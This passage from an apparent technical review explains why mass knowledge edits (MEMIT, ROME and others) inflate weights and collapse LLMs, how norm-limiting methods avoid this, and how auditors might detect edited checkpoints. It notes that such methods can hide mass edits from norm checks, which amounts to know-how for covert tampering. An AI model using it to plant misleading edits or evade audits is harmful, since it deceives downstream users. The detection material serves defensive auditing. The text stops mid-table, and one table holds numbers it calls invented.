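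Liu and colleagues tracked hyperspherical energy over 5,000 zsRE edits with six editors. Before collapse, the energy had a strong rank correlation with the editing scores, and it shifted rapidly when performance dropped. AlphaEdit kept the energy most stable and lasted longest. After 15,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the rows had clustered into a few narrow ranges of direction.

Two quantities that both drift during a long series of edits will correlate even if neither affects the other. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the changes from one batch to the next, which removes much of this shared trend. The relation remained statistically significant for efficacy and paraphrases. This doesn't show which change came first, because a batch that damages the model could alter both quantities at once.

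They also offer a theorem, which states that the change in output $\Delta V$ satisfies

$$\Delta V \ge \left(\frac{\Delta HE}{K}\right)^2$$

where $K$ depends on the original weights. This would make any large change in energy a guarantee of damage. But the proof assumes that the inputs are the standard coordinate vectors, one for each column, and in that case $\Delta V$ is simply the squared norm of the update. The theorem then amounts to saying that a small update can't change the energy much.

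The proof also assumes small updates, and it uses the rows at their original lengths instead of rescaling them to unit length. Doubling the length of every row leaves the hyperspherical energy unchanged under the definition, but changes it under the version in the proof. The experiments therefore support the measure better than the theorem does.

### Where the accounts differ

In an ordinary MEMIT series, these measures tend to change together, because one very large component affects them all. Simpler changes to a matrix separate them:

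| Change to the matrix | Norm | Condition number | LS | Hyperspherical energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every entry | Doubles | Same | Stays at 1 | Same |
| Divide the smallest singular value by 100 | Almost the same | 100 times as high | Stays at 1 | Almost the same |
| Rotate all input directions at random | Same | Same | Falls | Same |
| Add one very large rank-one component | Rises | Rises | Falls | Rises |

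A random rotation would make the matrix useless, because each key would get an output meant for another input. Of the four measures, only LS would detect it. Dividing a small singular value by 100 would barely change any output, but it would raise the condition number enough to make the matrix look badly damaged.

The accounts also lead to different remedies. Ma and colleagues designed PRUNE to shrink the large singular values of the summed updates while keeping their directions. Zhang and colleagues designed REVIVE to remove any part of an update that involves the dominant directions and leave the rest at full size. Liu and colleagues' SPHERE weakens updates along the main input directions of the weights to keep the rows spread out.

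Size alone can't explain the equal-norm results from Zhang and colleagues' noise or Cai and Cao's MEMIT variants. But O-Edit+ also tends to limit the largest singular value, because perpendicular influence vectors prevent updates from adding up fully. Its success is therefore compatible with both the condition-number and dominant-subspace accounts.

A more decisive test would add one component much larger than any original singular value, but only along input and output directions outside the dominant subspace. The model should fail if a high condition number is harmful in itself, but mostly keep working if the damage comes from disturbing the dominant directions.

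## How the growth ends in model collapse

An enlarged matrix affects a model's answers through the vectors it adds to the residual stream. Because every layer adds to the same running sum, the state after the last layer is

$$h^{N} = h^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{N} a^{l} + \sum_{l=1}^{N} m^{l}$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and $h^0$ is the token's initial vector. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from this sum, so a few very long terms can drown out all the others.

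### How the edited layers come to dominate

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta and colleagues measured how much each attention and MLP block contributes to the sum. After the 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B described earlier, they ran the model on 30,000 Wikipedia examples and divided the length of each block's output by the total length of all the outputs.

In the unedited model, the MLP block in layer 8 supplied 1 percent of the total. Its share rose to 7 percent with AlphaEdit and to almost 40 percent with MEMIT. After the MEMIT edits, the five edited layers together supplied 85 percent.

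These are shares of the summed lengths, and long vectors can partly cancel when the model adds them. A rough calculation suggests that the edited layers also dominate the vector sum. If their five outputs are perpendicular to one another, their sum is at least 46 percent as long as the total summed length. The sum of the other blocks' outputs reaches at most 15 percent, and only if they all point the same way. Even then, if the two sums are perpendicular, the final state has a cosine of 0.95 with the edited layers' sum.

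This hurts the rest of the model because a transformer rescales the stream to a standard length before each block uses it, and again before computing the output probabilities. Suppose the edited layers contribute a vector of length 3 and everything else contributes a perpendicular vector of length 4. The sum has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves the unedited part with length 0.80. If the edited part grows tenfold, the sum has length 30.3 and the unedited part drops to 0.13. The other layers still add the same information, but later blocks receive it at one sixth of its former strength.

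Gupta and colleagues call this effect "importance hacking". They argue that the growth helps edits succeed by letting the edited layers override the rest of the model, but also suppresses information needed for other tasks. The rescaling arithmetic supports the claim about lost information. However, successful edits don't require growth, since a single edit to a fresh model usually works with hardly any.

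### Why the stream can shrink while the weights grow

An edited model's residual stream can become shorter even though the edited matrix has grown. In the experiment mentioned earlier, 2,000 ROME edits to GPT2-XL cut the stream's length at layer 40 to about half. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through the model after 100, 500 and 2,000 edits. The stream kept its original length up to layer 17, which ROME edits, and then fell further below it with each layer and with more edits.

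The stream at layer 40 contains the outputs of more than 20 layers above the edited one. Gupta and colleagues attribute the result to the edited layer's outputs growing longer while those of later layers become shorter. Suppose the edited layer adds a vector of length 1 and all other layers together add a perpendicular vector of length 10, for a total length of 10.05. If the edited layer's vector grows to 3 and the other shrinks to 4, the total length is 5. The stream's length has halved, but the edited layer's share of the squared length has risen from 1 to 36 percent.

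The later layers probably produce smaller outputs because the rescaled stream contains less of what they learned to respond to. These smaller outputs raise the edited layers' share further, so a share of 85 percent does not measure how much the edited layers' outputs have grown.

To find out whether the stream's vectors had also moved to a different region of space, Gupta and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the unedited GPT2-XL. Each classifier learned to tell one layer's stream vectors from another's, using 800,000 vectors for training and 200,000 for testing. Accuracy was close to 100 percent for almost any two different layers. As a check, the team tried to separate vectors from the same layer, and accuracy was 50 percent, as expected from guessing.

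The team then applied these classifiers to the edited model. The classifiers began to fail directly after the edited layer, and their errors grew worse with more edits. After 2,000 edits, they assigned many vectors to the wrong layer.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the vectors had changed direction as well as length. The classifiers can't fully separate the two changes, because a linear classifier compares a weighted sum of a vector's entries with a fixed threshold, and halving the vector can move that sum across the threshold. A change in length could therefore explain many of the errors at layer 40, but it explains the errors just above layer 17 less well, because the stream had lost little of its length there.

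MEMIT also shifts the model's internal representations. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu and colleagues recorded the edited layer's representations for 1,000 factual prompts outside the edit series. The center of these representations moved and they spread out, much more after 500 edits than after 100.

### What a collapsed model does

A collapsed model no longer writes coherent text. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* includes samples from GPT-J after a series of ROME edits had broken it. The model wrote "CBS" dozens of times when asked to continue a sentence about the channel that aired *The Tonight Show*. It repeated "Finnish" in response to a prompt about the language people use in Kentucky, and it continued a prompt about Toronto's twin city with a jumble of commas, "and", "is" and fragments about Syrian aid. MEMIT led to similar failures.

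Generation entropy detects repetitive text but can miss jumbled text. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to write all 20,877 facts of a CounterFact series one at a time. Llama-3-8B's entropy score fell from 569 to 244, as expected for repetitive text. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 339 to 525, although its editing scores had collapsed just as completely.

The model also loses its general abilities. In the same series on Llama-3-8B, scores on GLUE tasks fell to nearly zero, typically within 4,000 edits, with MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT (which removes part of each update). Guessing would score much higher on most of these tasks. The scores are F1 values, which reach zero when a model never correctly gives the positive label, and a model that repeats one unrelated word gives no valid label at all.

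The number of edits before collapse varies widely:

| Model | Editor | Facts per update | Sign of collapse | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J and GPT2-XL | ROME, original code | 1 | Sudden loss of earlier edits | 100 to 1,000 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 1 | Sudden loss of earlier edits | About 1,400 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 1 | Sudden loss of earlier edits | About 4,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 100 | GLUE scores near zero | 3,000 |
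| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 100 | GLUE scores near zero | 8,000 |

The figures for batches of 100 come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others from *Model Editing at Scale*. The 1,400 figure for GPT-J agrees well with Liu and colleagues' threshold test, in which the model had collapsed by 1,600 single-fact MEMIT edits.

### Why the CounterFact score stops near 50

The CounterFact scores of a collapsed model settle near 50 percent, while its zsRE scores fall to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues found this in three models after MEMIT had written the entire CounterFact series and, in separate runs, 19,086 zsRE facts:

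| Model | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase | CounterFact neighborhood | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.95 | 50.95 | 49.05 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.27 | 51.28 | 48.73 | 0.00 |
| GPT-J | 49.47 | 49.54 | 50.54 | 2.01 |

This follows from the scoring rules described earlier. A broken model almost never ranks the correct zsRE answer first, but one of the two CounterFact objects is always more probable than the other, even if both probabilities are negligible.

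The CounterFact figures also suggest that the prompt has no effect on which object the collapsed models rank higher. In each row, efficacy and paraphrase are almost equal, and efficacy and neighborhood add up to 100 within rounding. The same two objects are compared on every prompt of a record. The new object should rank higher on prompts about the edited subject and lower on prompts about its neighbors. If the prompt makes no difference, the same object ranks higher on every prompt, so the record passes the efficacy and paraphrase tests and fails the neighborhood test, or the reverse. Efficacy then equals paraphrase, and efficacy and neighborhood add up to 100.

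A singular value far larger than the rest could produce this behavior. The matrix's output would then lie along almost the same line for nearly every key, and the rescaling would remove differences in length. If the edited layers also dominate the final state, very different prompts will produce similar final states.

A collapsed model's score of 50 can even look like an improvement, because the unedited Llama-3-8B has an overall score of only about 12. The unedited model prefers the true object in most cases, so its efficacy is 7.2 and its paraphrase score is 9.4. To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues, who developed SPHERE, require the new object to be the model's top prediction on CounterFact as well, so their CounterFact scores are not comparable with those in most other papers.

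Zhang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both used MEMIT to write 10,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, but the first team measured an efficacy of 0.08 percent and the second 96.45 percent. Their results with AlphaEdit were close, at 90.6 and 89.3 percent, so a difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the gap. Different MEMIT settings or code may be responsible.

Gupta and colleagues' model did collapse after the same number of CounterFact facts, so the kind of fact may matter as much as the number. The true answers in zsRE are easier to write into a model than CounterFact's false ones.

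### Slow decline and sudden failure

Models often deteriorate slowly before they break. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes these two phases in GPT-J and GPT2-XL during series of single-fact edits with no repeated subjects.

During gradual forgetting, the model slowly loses earlier edits and neighboring facts. Most new edits still succeed in this phase, but the model may also lose particular skills. With MEMIT, for example, GPT2-XL stopped recognizing paraphrases long before it broke down. In the catastrophic phase, the model abruptly forgets almost all earlier edits, new edits begin to fail, and its GLUE scores drop to zero. The distance between the edited and original weights rises slowly in the gradual phase and jumps when the catastrophic phase begins. Fine-tuning a single layer caused only gradual forgetting.

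Even smooth growth can end in apparently sudden failure. Suppose the edited layers' output starts at one tenth the length of everything else, is perpendicular to it, and keeps doubling. After rescaling, the unedited part starts at 99.5 percent of the standard length. Three doublings reduce this to 78 percent, and three more to 15 percent. If the doublings come at regular intervals, as the exponential law predicts, the model works almost normally for a long time and then loses most of the information from its other layers fairly quickly.

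A sudden failure could also be due to one particularly harmful edit. Researchers tested this by taking the facts whose edits had broken a model and writing each into a fresh copy as its first edit. With MEMIT, the fresh model survived, so the earlier edits must have contributed to the collapse. With ROME, the fresh model broke immediately. Such edits, called disabling edits, moved the weights on average about 400 times as far as normal edits did.

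### How a single ROME edit could break a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, independently found such edits. When they used ROME to make GPT-J state that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model produced meaningless text. They then tested facts from CounterFact, each on a fresh copy of the model, and found edits that broke GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. In a similar test on GPT-J, no zsRE fact broke the model.

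The researchers measured perplexity to find the broken models quickly. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probability to ordinary text. The usual editing scores could mislead. One edit made GPT2-XL name Microsoft as the maker of Motion, an Apple product. The edited model passed the test of whether unrelated facts stay unchanged, but its perplexity was 6,275 and it scored 54.6 percent on PIQA, a set of questions with two possible answers each. Another edit, which changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto, failed the test for unrelated facts, yet perplexity was 68, about the same as before editing, and the PIQA score was 70.8 percent.

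Two groups traced the disabling edits to an error in ROME's code. As Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) explain in *Rebuilding ROME*, the code used two different keys where the formula has one. One was the intended, averaged key $k$. The other, $k^o$, came from the prompt without any added text. The code computed

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk^{o})\,k^{T}C^{-1}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k^{o}}$$

In the correct formula, the denominator is $k^T C^{-1} k$, which is always positive. If the formula uses two different keys instead, the denominator can be close to zero even if both keys have normal lengths.

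For example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, $k = (1, 0)$ and $k^o = (0.01, 1)$. The denominator is 0.01, so the code multiplies the update by 100. The edited matrix still maps $k^o$ exactly to the target value, because the small overlap between the keys cancels the factor of 100. But its output for $k$ changes by 100 times the gap. This explains how a disabling edit could succeed on its own prompt while ruining the model.

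*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the denominators in GPT2-XL had an average absolute value of 0.04 for edits that broke the model and 9.60 for normal ones. The numerators differed only by a factor of two, so the small denominators accounted for nearly all of the excess.

The length and position of the subject explain why only certain facts caused trouble. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, almost every edit that disabled the model had a subject that was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token can't draw on any earlier text, and its internal vectors differ strongly from those of later tokens. Adding a random beginning moves the subject away from the first position, so the key computed with that beginning no longer resembles the key computed without it.

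Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral normally avoid this problem because their tokenizers add a marker before the text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models broke too. Llama-2-7B also had 21 disabling edits of another kind. Their subjects all ended in a period, and the team did not fully explain why these edits disabled the model.

The remedy is to use the same key throughout. With the averaged key, the highest perplexity among the edits that had disabled GPT2-XL fell from 26,085 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. Few of these edits worked at first, because the test prompts still began with the subject. When Yang and colleagues also added random text to the start of the prompts, all the edits succeeded, but only 17 percent carried over to rephrased prompts.

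Gupta and colleagues tested the correction, which they named r-ROME, over 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J. Its overall CounterFact score was 80.2, compared with 57.5 for the original code. Using the unaveraged key throughout also raised the score, to 75.6, so the mismatch between the keys had caused the failures. Older comparisons that used the original code, including the one in *Model Editing at Scale*, therefore make ROME look less durable than it is.

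MEMIT's formula rules out this error because it uses the same key throughout and adds $\lambda$ to the denominator, keeping it from falling below $\lambda$. This is probably why the breaking facts didn't harm a fresh model when MEMIT inserted them. *Model Editing at Scale* had instead suggested that MEMIT was more robust because it spread each edit over several layers.

With the r-ROME correction, the updates still grew gradually over a long series of edits, and the model's general abilities still declined as the number of edits increased.

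A single edit with the old ROME code can also produce a very large norm, so a large norm does not prove that a model was edited many times. The rank of the weight difference can help tell these cases apart, since a single faulty ROME edit leaves a rank-one difference in one matrix.

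## What happens when the growth is held down

Several editors keep models usable through long series of edits, and most also limit the growth of the edited matrices. Each can serve as a test of whether growth causes model collapse. If it does, limiting growth should keep the model working. If a model can still work after thousands of edits while the norms of its edited matrices stay near their original values, an ordinary norm is weak evidence that a checkpoint is unedited.

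### A penalty on weight changes

ENCORE, the editor of Gupta and colleagues, adds a third term, $\lambda_n\|\hat W - W\|^2$, to the preservation and memorization terms of MEMIT's least-squares problem. The update formula becomes

$$\Delta = RK^T\left(\lambda C + KK^T + \lambda_n I\right)^{-1}$$

For Llama-3-8B the settings are $\lambda = 15{,}000$ and $\lambda_n = 20$, so the new term adds 20 to every eigenvalue of $\lambda C$. This has little effect along directions that ordinary text uses heavily and the most effect along the rarest directions, where plain MEMIT can make large changes with little penalty. By the same argument as for the linear ceiling, the norm of an update is at most $1/(2\sqrt{20})$, or about 0.11, times the norm of the residual $R$.

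Gupta and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on distance from the original weights. In a series of edits, however, $W$ must be the matrix that the previous update left, because starting again from the unedited matrix would discard the earlier edits. The penalty therefore limits the size of each step but does not pull the matrix back toward the base model. If residuals grow along with the matrix, the feedback loop can continue more slowly.

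The team compared the penalty and early stopping, separately and together, over 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. These figures are from the preprint; the published version gives 62.2 for early stopping alone on Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Overall score, Llama-2-7B | Overall score, Llama-3-8B | Generation entropy, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 67.9 | 50.1 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 73.9 | 57.2 | 561 |
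| MEMIT with the penalty | 74.9 | 71.9 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 76.0 | 73.7 | 524 |

On Llama-3-8B, the penalty brought most of the gain in editing scores, but the model's text stayed as repetitive as with plain MEMIT. Early stopping removed much of that repetition. The penalty was mostly responsible for preserving general abilities on Llama-2-7B, while Llama-3-8B needed both measures. With both, average accuracy on six language tasks held up through all 10,000 edits. Each task had only 100 questions, so the test could have missed small losses.

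The penalty makes edits less effective when there is no collapse to prevent. On zsRE, where plain MEMIT did not collapse over all 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the penalty lowered efficacy from 96.5 to 90.4 percent, and ENCORE reached 93.2 percent.

The penalty also failed to help EMMET. On Llama-2-7B, the best nonzero setting for editing lowered the overall score from 76.3 to 74.1 and made general abilities worse. A stronger penalty left general abilities about the same as with no penalty but reduced editing performance further. EMMET's exact constraint probably explains this. Any update that closes a gap $r$ for a key $k$ must have a norm of at least $|r|/|k|$. A penalty can push the update toward that minimum only by reducing the influence of $C$, which disturbs the outputs for ordinary text. AlphaEdit's objective already contains a norm penalty, and its matrices still doubled in size.

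### Target values of a fixed length

Norm anchoring acts earlier, on the target values. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu and colleagues first make 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model and compute the root mean square length $\tau$ of the resulting targets. During the series, the editor searches for each target $\hat v$ as usual, keeps its direction, and sets its length to $\tau$:

$$v_{new} = \frac{\tau}{|\hat v|}\,\hat v$$

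New values then no longer lengthen as the matrix grows, so $s_{new} = 0$ in the growth equation. Its solution becomes

$$x_n \approx r^n x_0 + \beta\,(1 - r^n), \qquad r = 1 - K s_{old}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\tau^2 - b_{old}}{s_{old}}$$

In the experiments, $r$ lies between 0 and 1, so the squared norm settles at $\beta$. At that size, the old values have the same average squared length as the targets. If the matrix grows larger, the edits replace longer values with shorter ones and shrink it again. Like the exponential law, this prediction depends on fitted lines. With the measured $C$, it applies to the weighted norm, so the plain Frobenius norm can still drift somewhat.

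Liu and colleagues added anchoring to four editors and wrote CounterFact facts into the models one at a time, in a series that ended at 20,877 edits. The table gives the number of edits at which each model collapsed, using the same threshold as before.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, anchored | GPT-J | GPT-J, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
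| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse | 17,000 | No collapse |

To test whether anchoring achieved this simply by weakening every edit, the team made 1,000 separate edits, each on a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B. MEMIT's overall score was 88.5 without anchoring and 89.2 with it. Among the quarter of facts whose targets anchoring shortened most, the score fell only from 93.0 to 91.8. The exact length made little difference. With $\tau$ set between 4.6 and 6.0, anchored AlphaEdit scored between 83.0 and 83.9 after 4,000 edits.

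The benefit of anchoring varied by model. At the end of the CounterFact series, it had raised AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama-3-8B from 66.3 to 98.0 percent, and most GLUE scores were stable, although paraphrase detection declined. On Qwen2.5-7B, efficacy rose only from 84.6 to 90.4 percent, and the paraphrase score fell from 58.4 to 55.1.

Anchoring also kept ENCORE working for more edits. Liu and colleagues tested ENCORE with and without anchoring on WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to the Wikidata knowledge base, with one fact per update. ENCORE alone collapsed at around 25,000 edits. At 32,541 edits, its average score was 3.8, compared with 63.5 with anchoring. We would expect this result if ENCORE's penalty slows the feedback loop without stopping it.

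### Shrinking the sum of the updates

PRUNE leaves the edits alone and treats their sum. Ma and colleagues add up all the updates to a matrix, decompose the sum into its singular values $\hat\sigma_i$, and compare each with $\sigma_{max}$, the largest singular value of the unedited matrix. Values up to $\sigma_{max}$ stay as they are. Larger ones become

$$\bar\sigma_i = \sigma_{max} + \log_b\frac{\hat\sigma_i}{\sigma_{max}}$$

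where $b$ is a setting. If $\sigma_{max}$ were 10, for example, and $b$ the base of natural logarithms, a singular value of 935 would shrink to about 14.5. All directions of the summed update survive, including those that the edits strengthened most.

In the main experiments, Ma and colleagues applied PRUNE once, after the last edit. After 100 single-fact MEMIT edits on zsRE, Llama-2-7B's scores on general tasks had dropped almost to zero. With PRUNE, they stayed close to those of the unedited model, and the edits also remained more effective. With MEND, PRUNE extended the usable series only from about 10 edits to 20. It also recovered only part of a harder set of edits that changed the definitions of concepts. After 200 of these with ROME, efficacy was 35.8 percent with PRUNE and 10.1 percent without it.

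PRUNE fails on longer series of edits. In the one-at-a-time test on Llama-3-8B, it failed at the same checkpoint as plain MEMIT. Batching the edits did not help. After 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, Zhang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 60.0 percent for PRUNE and 62.3 percent for MEMIT. Shrinking the summed update at the end cannot correct target values that the editor computed on an already damaged model. The rule also allows many directions to accumulate at or near $\sigma_{max}$, where each is about as strong as the strongest direction in the original matrix.

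### Keeping updates out of the dominant directions

REVIVE, developed by Zhang and colleagues, filters each update before the editor applies it. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the output and input directions of the matrix, in order of their singular values. Any update can be written as

$$\Delta = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,u_i v_j^T$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength with which the update turns input direction $v_j$ into output direction $u_i$. REVIVE protects the top $k$ components, by default those that hold a tenth of the sum of the singular values. It deletes every term with $i \le k$ or $j \le k$.

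For a diagonal matrix such as $\mathrm{diag}(5, 4, 1)$, the directions are the coordinate axes, and protecting the top component means clearing the first row and column of the update:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filtered update maps each protected input direction to zero, so the matrix still stretches that direction exactly as before. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the dominant directions of Llama-3-8B stayed fixed during MEMIT edits with REVIVE, instead of rotating as they did with plain MEMIT.

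Although REVIVE contains no explicit limit on the norm, it nearly eliminated the growth. Plain MEMIT had left GPT-J's layer-3 matrix with a norm of 20,947 after 10,000 CounterFact edits. The same number of edits with REVIVE produced the values below. The last column shows how evenly the weight is spread over the matrix, by the same measure as before:

| Edits | Norm with REVIVE | Norm ratio | Evenness |
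|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 153.6 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| 4,000 | 156.5 | 1.48 | 0.60 |
| 6,000 | 159.3 | 1.51 | 0.61 |
| 8,000 | 161.4 | 1.53 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 163.5 | 1.55 | 0.62 |

More than four fifths of the increase came in the first 2,000 edits. The growth then nearly stopped, possibly because of how REVIVE is implemented. Its description refers to the directions of the original matrix, but the code recomputes them from the current matrix before each update. Once edits have made a new component strong enough to rank among the dominant ones, REVIVE protects it too, and later edits can no longer enlarge it.

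Edits still worked with REVIVE. On GPT-J, efficacy after 10,000 edits was 97.6 percent with REVIVE and 54.0 percent with plain MEMIT. On Llama-3-8B, the editing methods that Zhang and colleagues combined with REVIVE kept an average of 86 percent of the model's GLUE performance. After 20,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT with REVIVE had an efficacy of 91.9 percent. The filter also helped MEND, which has no closed-form update. After 1,000 single zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEND's efficacy was 81.2 percent with the filter and zero without it.

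Protecting more of the matrix leaves less room for new facts. When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share on Llama-3-8B from 5 to 30 percent, the paraphrase score fell from 86.0 to 67.6 and the neighborhood score rose from 59.7 to 71.9.

SPHERE, which Liu and colleagues based on their work on hyperspherical energy, filters only the input side. It collects the dominant input directions of the weights as the columns of a matrix $U$ and multiplies each update by a projection:

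$$\Delta' = \Delta\left(I - \alpha\,UU^T\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the projection removes these directions from the update, and with a smaller $\alpha$ it weakens them. SPHERE improved editing performance on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 16.41 percent over the best existing method. Adding the projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT improved their editing performance by an average of 38.71 percent. The projection cannot lengthen an update, so SPHERE limits the update's size as well as its direction.

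### Running normalization

Another approach adjusts the vectors from which an editor computes its updates. UltraEdit computes each update in one step from a hidden state and its gradient, and it continually normalizes these vectors as their distribution shifts over the series of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies the use of running normalization over hundreds of thousands of edits.

When Liu and colleagues applied edits one at a time, UltraEdit worked much better on zsRE than on CounterFact. After 19,086 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, its efficacy was 77.6 percent, while MEMIT's was below 1 percent. After the full CounterFact series, UltraEdit's efficacy was 60.1 percent, though the edited model's generation entropy was close to that of the unedited model. These scores show that normalization can prevent a complete breakdown, but they don't measure how large the edited matrices become.

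### Does the growth cause the collapse?

PRUNE's short runs give the most direct evidence that the growth itself harms the model. PRUNE acts only after the last edit, so the restrained and unrestrained models come from the same kind of editing series and differ only in the large singular values of the summed update. Shrinking those values preserved general abilities that the model otherwise lost, so very large components were causing much of the damage at that stage.

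Norm anchoring adds evidence about the feedback loop. It changes each target's length but not its direction, barely affects single edits, and delays failure in every editor that Liu and colleagues tried. ENCORE and REVIVE restrain growth in quite different ways and also delay failure. Since all three methods limit growth and postpone collapse, the two are probably related.

Weight growth does not fully explain the damage. MEMIT with anchoring failed at 1,500 edits on Llama-3-8B even though the explosive growth was gone. ENCORE's penalty, used alone, improved the editing scores, but the generated text remained repetitive. Cai and Cao's simpler variants of MEMIT had about half its norm but scored almost as poorly. The norms of AlphaEdit's matrices in Llama-3-8B only doubled over a series of edits long enough to destroy the model's general abilities.

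Each remedy that limits weight growth also changes something else. Shortening the target values also shortens the influence vectors, which reduces interference between edits. ENCORE's penalty mainly suppresses changes along rare input directions, where the activation vectors of different facts tend to overlap. REVIVE and SPHERE restrict the directions an update may use, which also shortens the update. Success with any of these methods therefore fits more than one explanation of the collapse.

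AlphaEdit's formula already keeps one fact's key from triggering the updates for other facts, and once anchoring removed the growth in target values, the model survived the whole series of edits. MEMIT lacks that protection, so anchoring only let the model withstand a limited number of additional edits. This difference suggests that growth speeds up the collapse and makes it more severe, but that interference between edits can ruin a model even without growth.

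### How small the mark can be

A model can receive thousands of edits without the very large weight norms that plain MEMIT produces. With REVIVE, 10,000 edits raised the norm of GPT-J's layer-3 matrix by only 55 percent. A search for matrices at ten times their normal size would miss this model, so a modest norm does not rule out mass editing.

Protection also takes little extra time or code. For 100 facts in GPT-J, REVIVE increased the running time from 319 to 332 seconds, and norm anchoring adds one line of code. Someone who wants the edited model to work well has good reason to use such methods, even if they aren't trying to hide the edits. Liu and colleagues warn that more stable editing could make misleading or harmful edits easier to apply at scale.

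The edits are still easy to see for anyone who has the base model. In the REVIVE experiment, the weight matrix's norm grew from 105.5 to 163.5, so by the triangle inequality the weight difference has a norm of at least $163.5 - 105.5 = 58$, or 55 percent of the original norm. If the summed update were unrelated to the original weights, their squared norms would add, and the difference would have a norm of about 125, larger than that of the original matrix. The evenness measure also fell from 0.80 to 0.62, so the added weight is still concentrated in relatively few entries.

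The filter could also leave its own mark on the weights. If REVIVE protects the same input directions throughout a series of edits, the weight difference maps all of them to zero, apart from rounding errors. Nothing in ordinary training would specifically preserve a matrix's strongest directions. This prediction follows from the formula and would need testing on real checkpoints, particularly because the protected directions can change when REVIVE recomputes them.

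## What the traces show in a published checkpoint

Suppose a publisher offers a checkpoint as an unmodified copy of Llama-3-8B. An examiner who has the original model can subtract its weights from the checkpoint's to see whether any differ. If they differ by more than a change of file format can explain, the publisher's description is false. It is harder to tell whether the cause was mass editing, ordinary training or something else.

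No published study appears to have used norm growth or spectral changes to detect mass MEMIT edits and measured the false alarm rate. The idea that they could work this way is inferred from research on editing. Tests of detectors for other kinds of tampering give some idea of the likely error rates.

### Matching the two checkpoints

The comparison depends on having the right base model. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) presents an audit for checkpoints altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The audit compares each checkpoint with a reference model, and it failed when the reference was itself an altered copy. Similarly, if a publisher supplies both the suspect checkpoint and its supposed base, both may contain the same edits, in which case the weight difference will be zero. The examiner should therefore get the base from its original developer.

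If the suspect file has the same hash (a short fingerprint computed from the whole file) as the developer's, the two are identical. But as Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a hash shows only that a file matches an expected value, so someone trustworthy must vouch for that value. A different hash is only weak evidence that the weights were edited, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash.

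The examiner then pairs the tensors, the arrays in which a checkpoint stores its weights. Some formats store a matrix transposed or combine several matrices into one tensor. Comparing such tensors without rearranging them would produce large false differences.

Rounding 32-bit weights to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, also changes each entry by up to 0.4 percent and every matrix by about 0.15 percent of its norm. If the examiner rounds the base weights the same way, unedited matrices should match exactly.

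Rounding can also erase part of an edit. If both models use bfloat16, a change of less than about 0.2 percent in an entry disappears when the editor saves the matrix, because the nearest number the format can store is the old one. A small single edit may then change only some entries, and the weight difference will no longer have rank exactly one.

Quantization, which stores weights in very few bits, causes much larger errors. Rounding normally distributed weights to 16 evenly spaced levels from −2.7 to 2.7 standard deviations produces an error of about 10 percent of the matrix's norm. Some developers release their models only in quantized form. Tanveer had to convert one such model, gpt-oss-20b, from 4-bit weights to bfloat16 to compute gradients. An examiner who knows how the publisher quantized a checkpoint can quantize the base model the same way.

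### Locating the difference

The examiner can now compute the relative difference of every matrix:

$$d = \frac{\|W_{suspect} - W_{base}\|}{\|W_{base}\|}$$

The relative difference $d$ is much more sensitive than the norm ratio. If a change is unrelated to the existing weights, the norm ratio is $\sqrt{1+d^2}$, so a relative difference of 0.10 raises the norm by only 0.5 percent.

Plotting $d$ against the layer number, with a separate line for each type of matrix, shows where the weights changed. The following table illustrates, with invented numbers, what a few hundred edits to Llama-3-8B might look like. The last column gives the number of singular values of the weight difference that are clearly above rounding noise.

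| Layer | Relative difference, output projection | Norm ratio, output projection | Relative difference, all other matrices | Singular values above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
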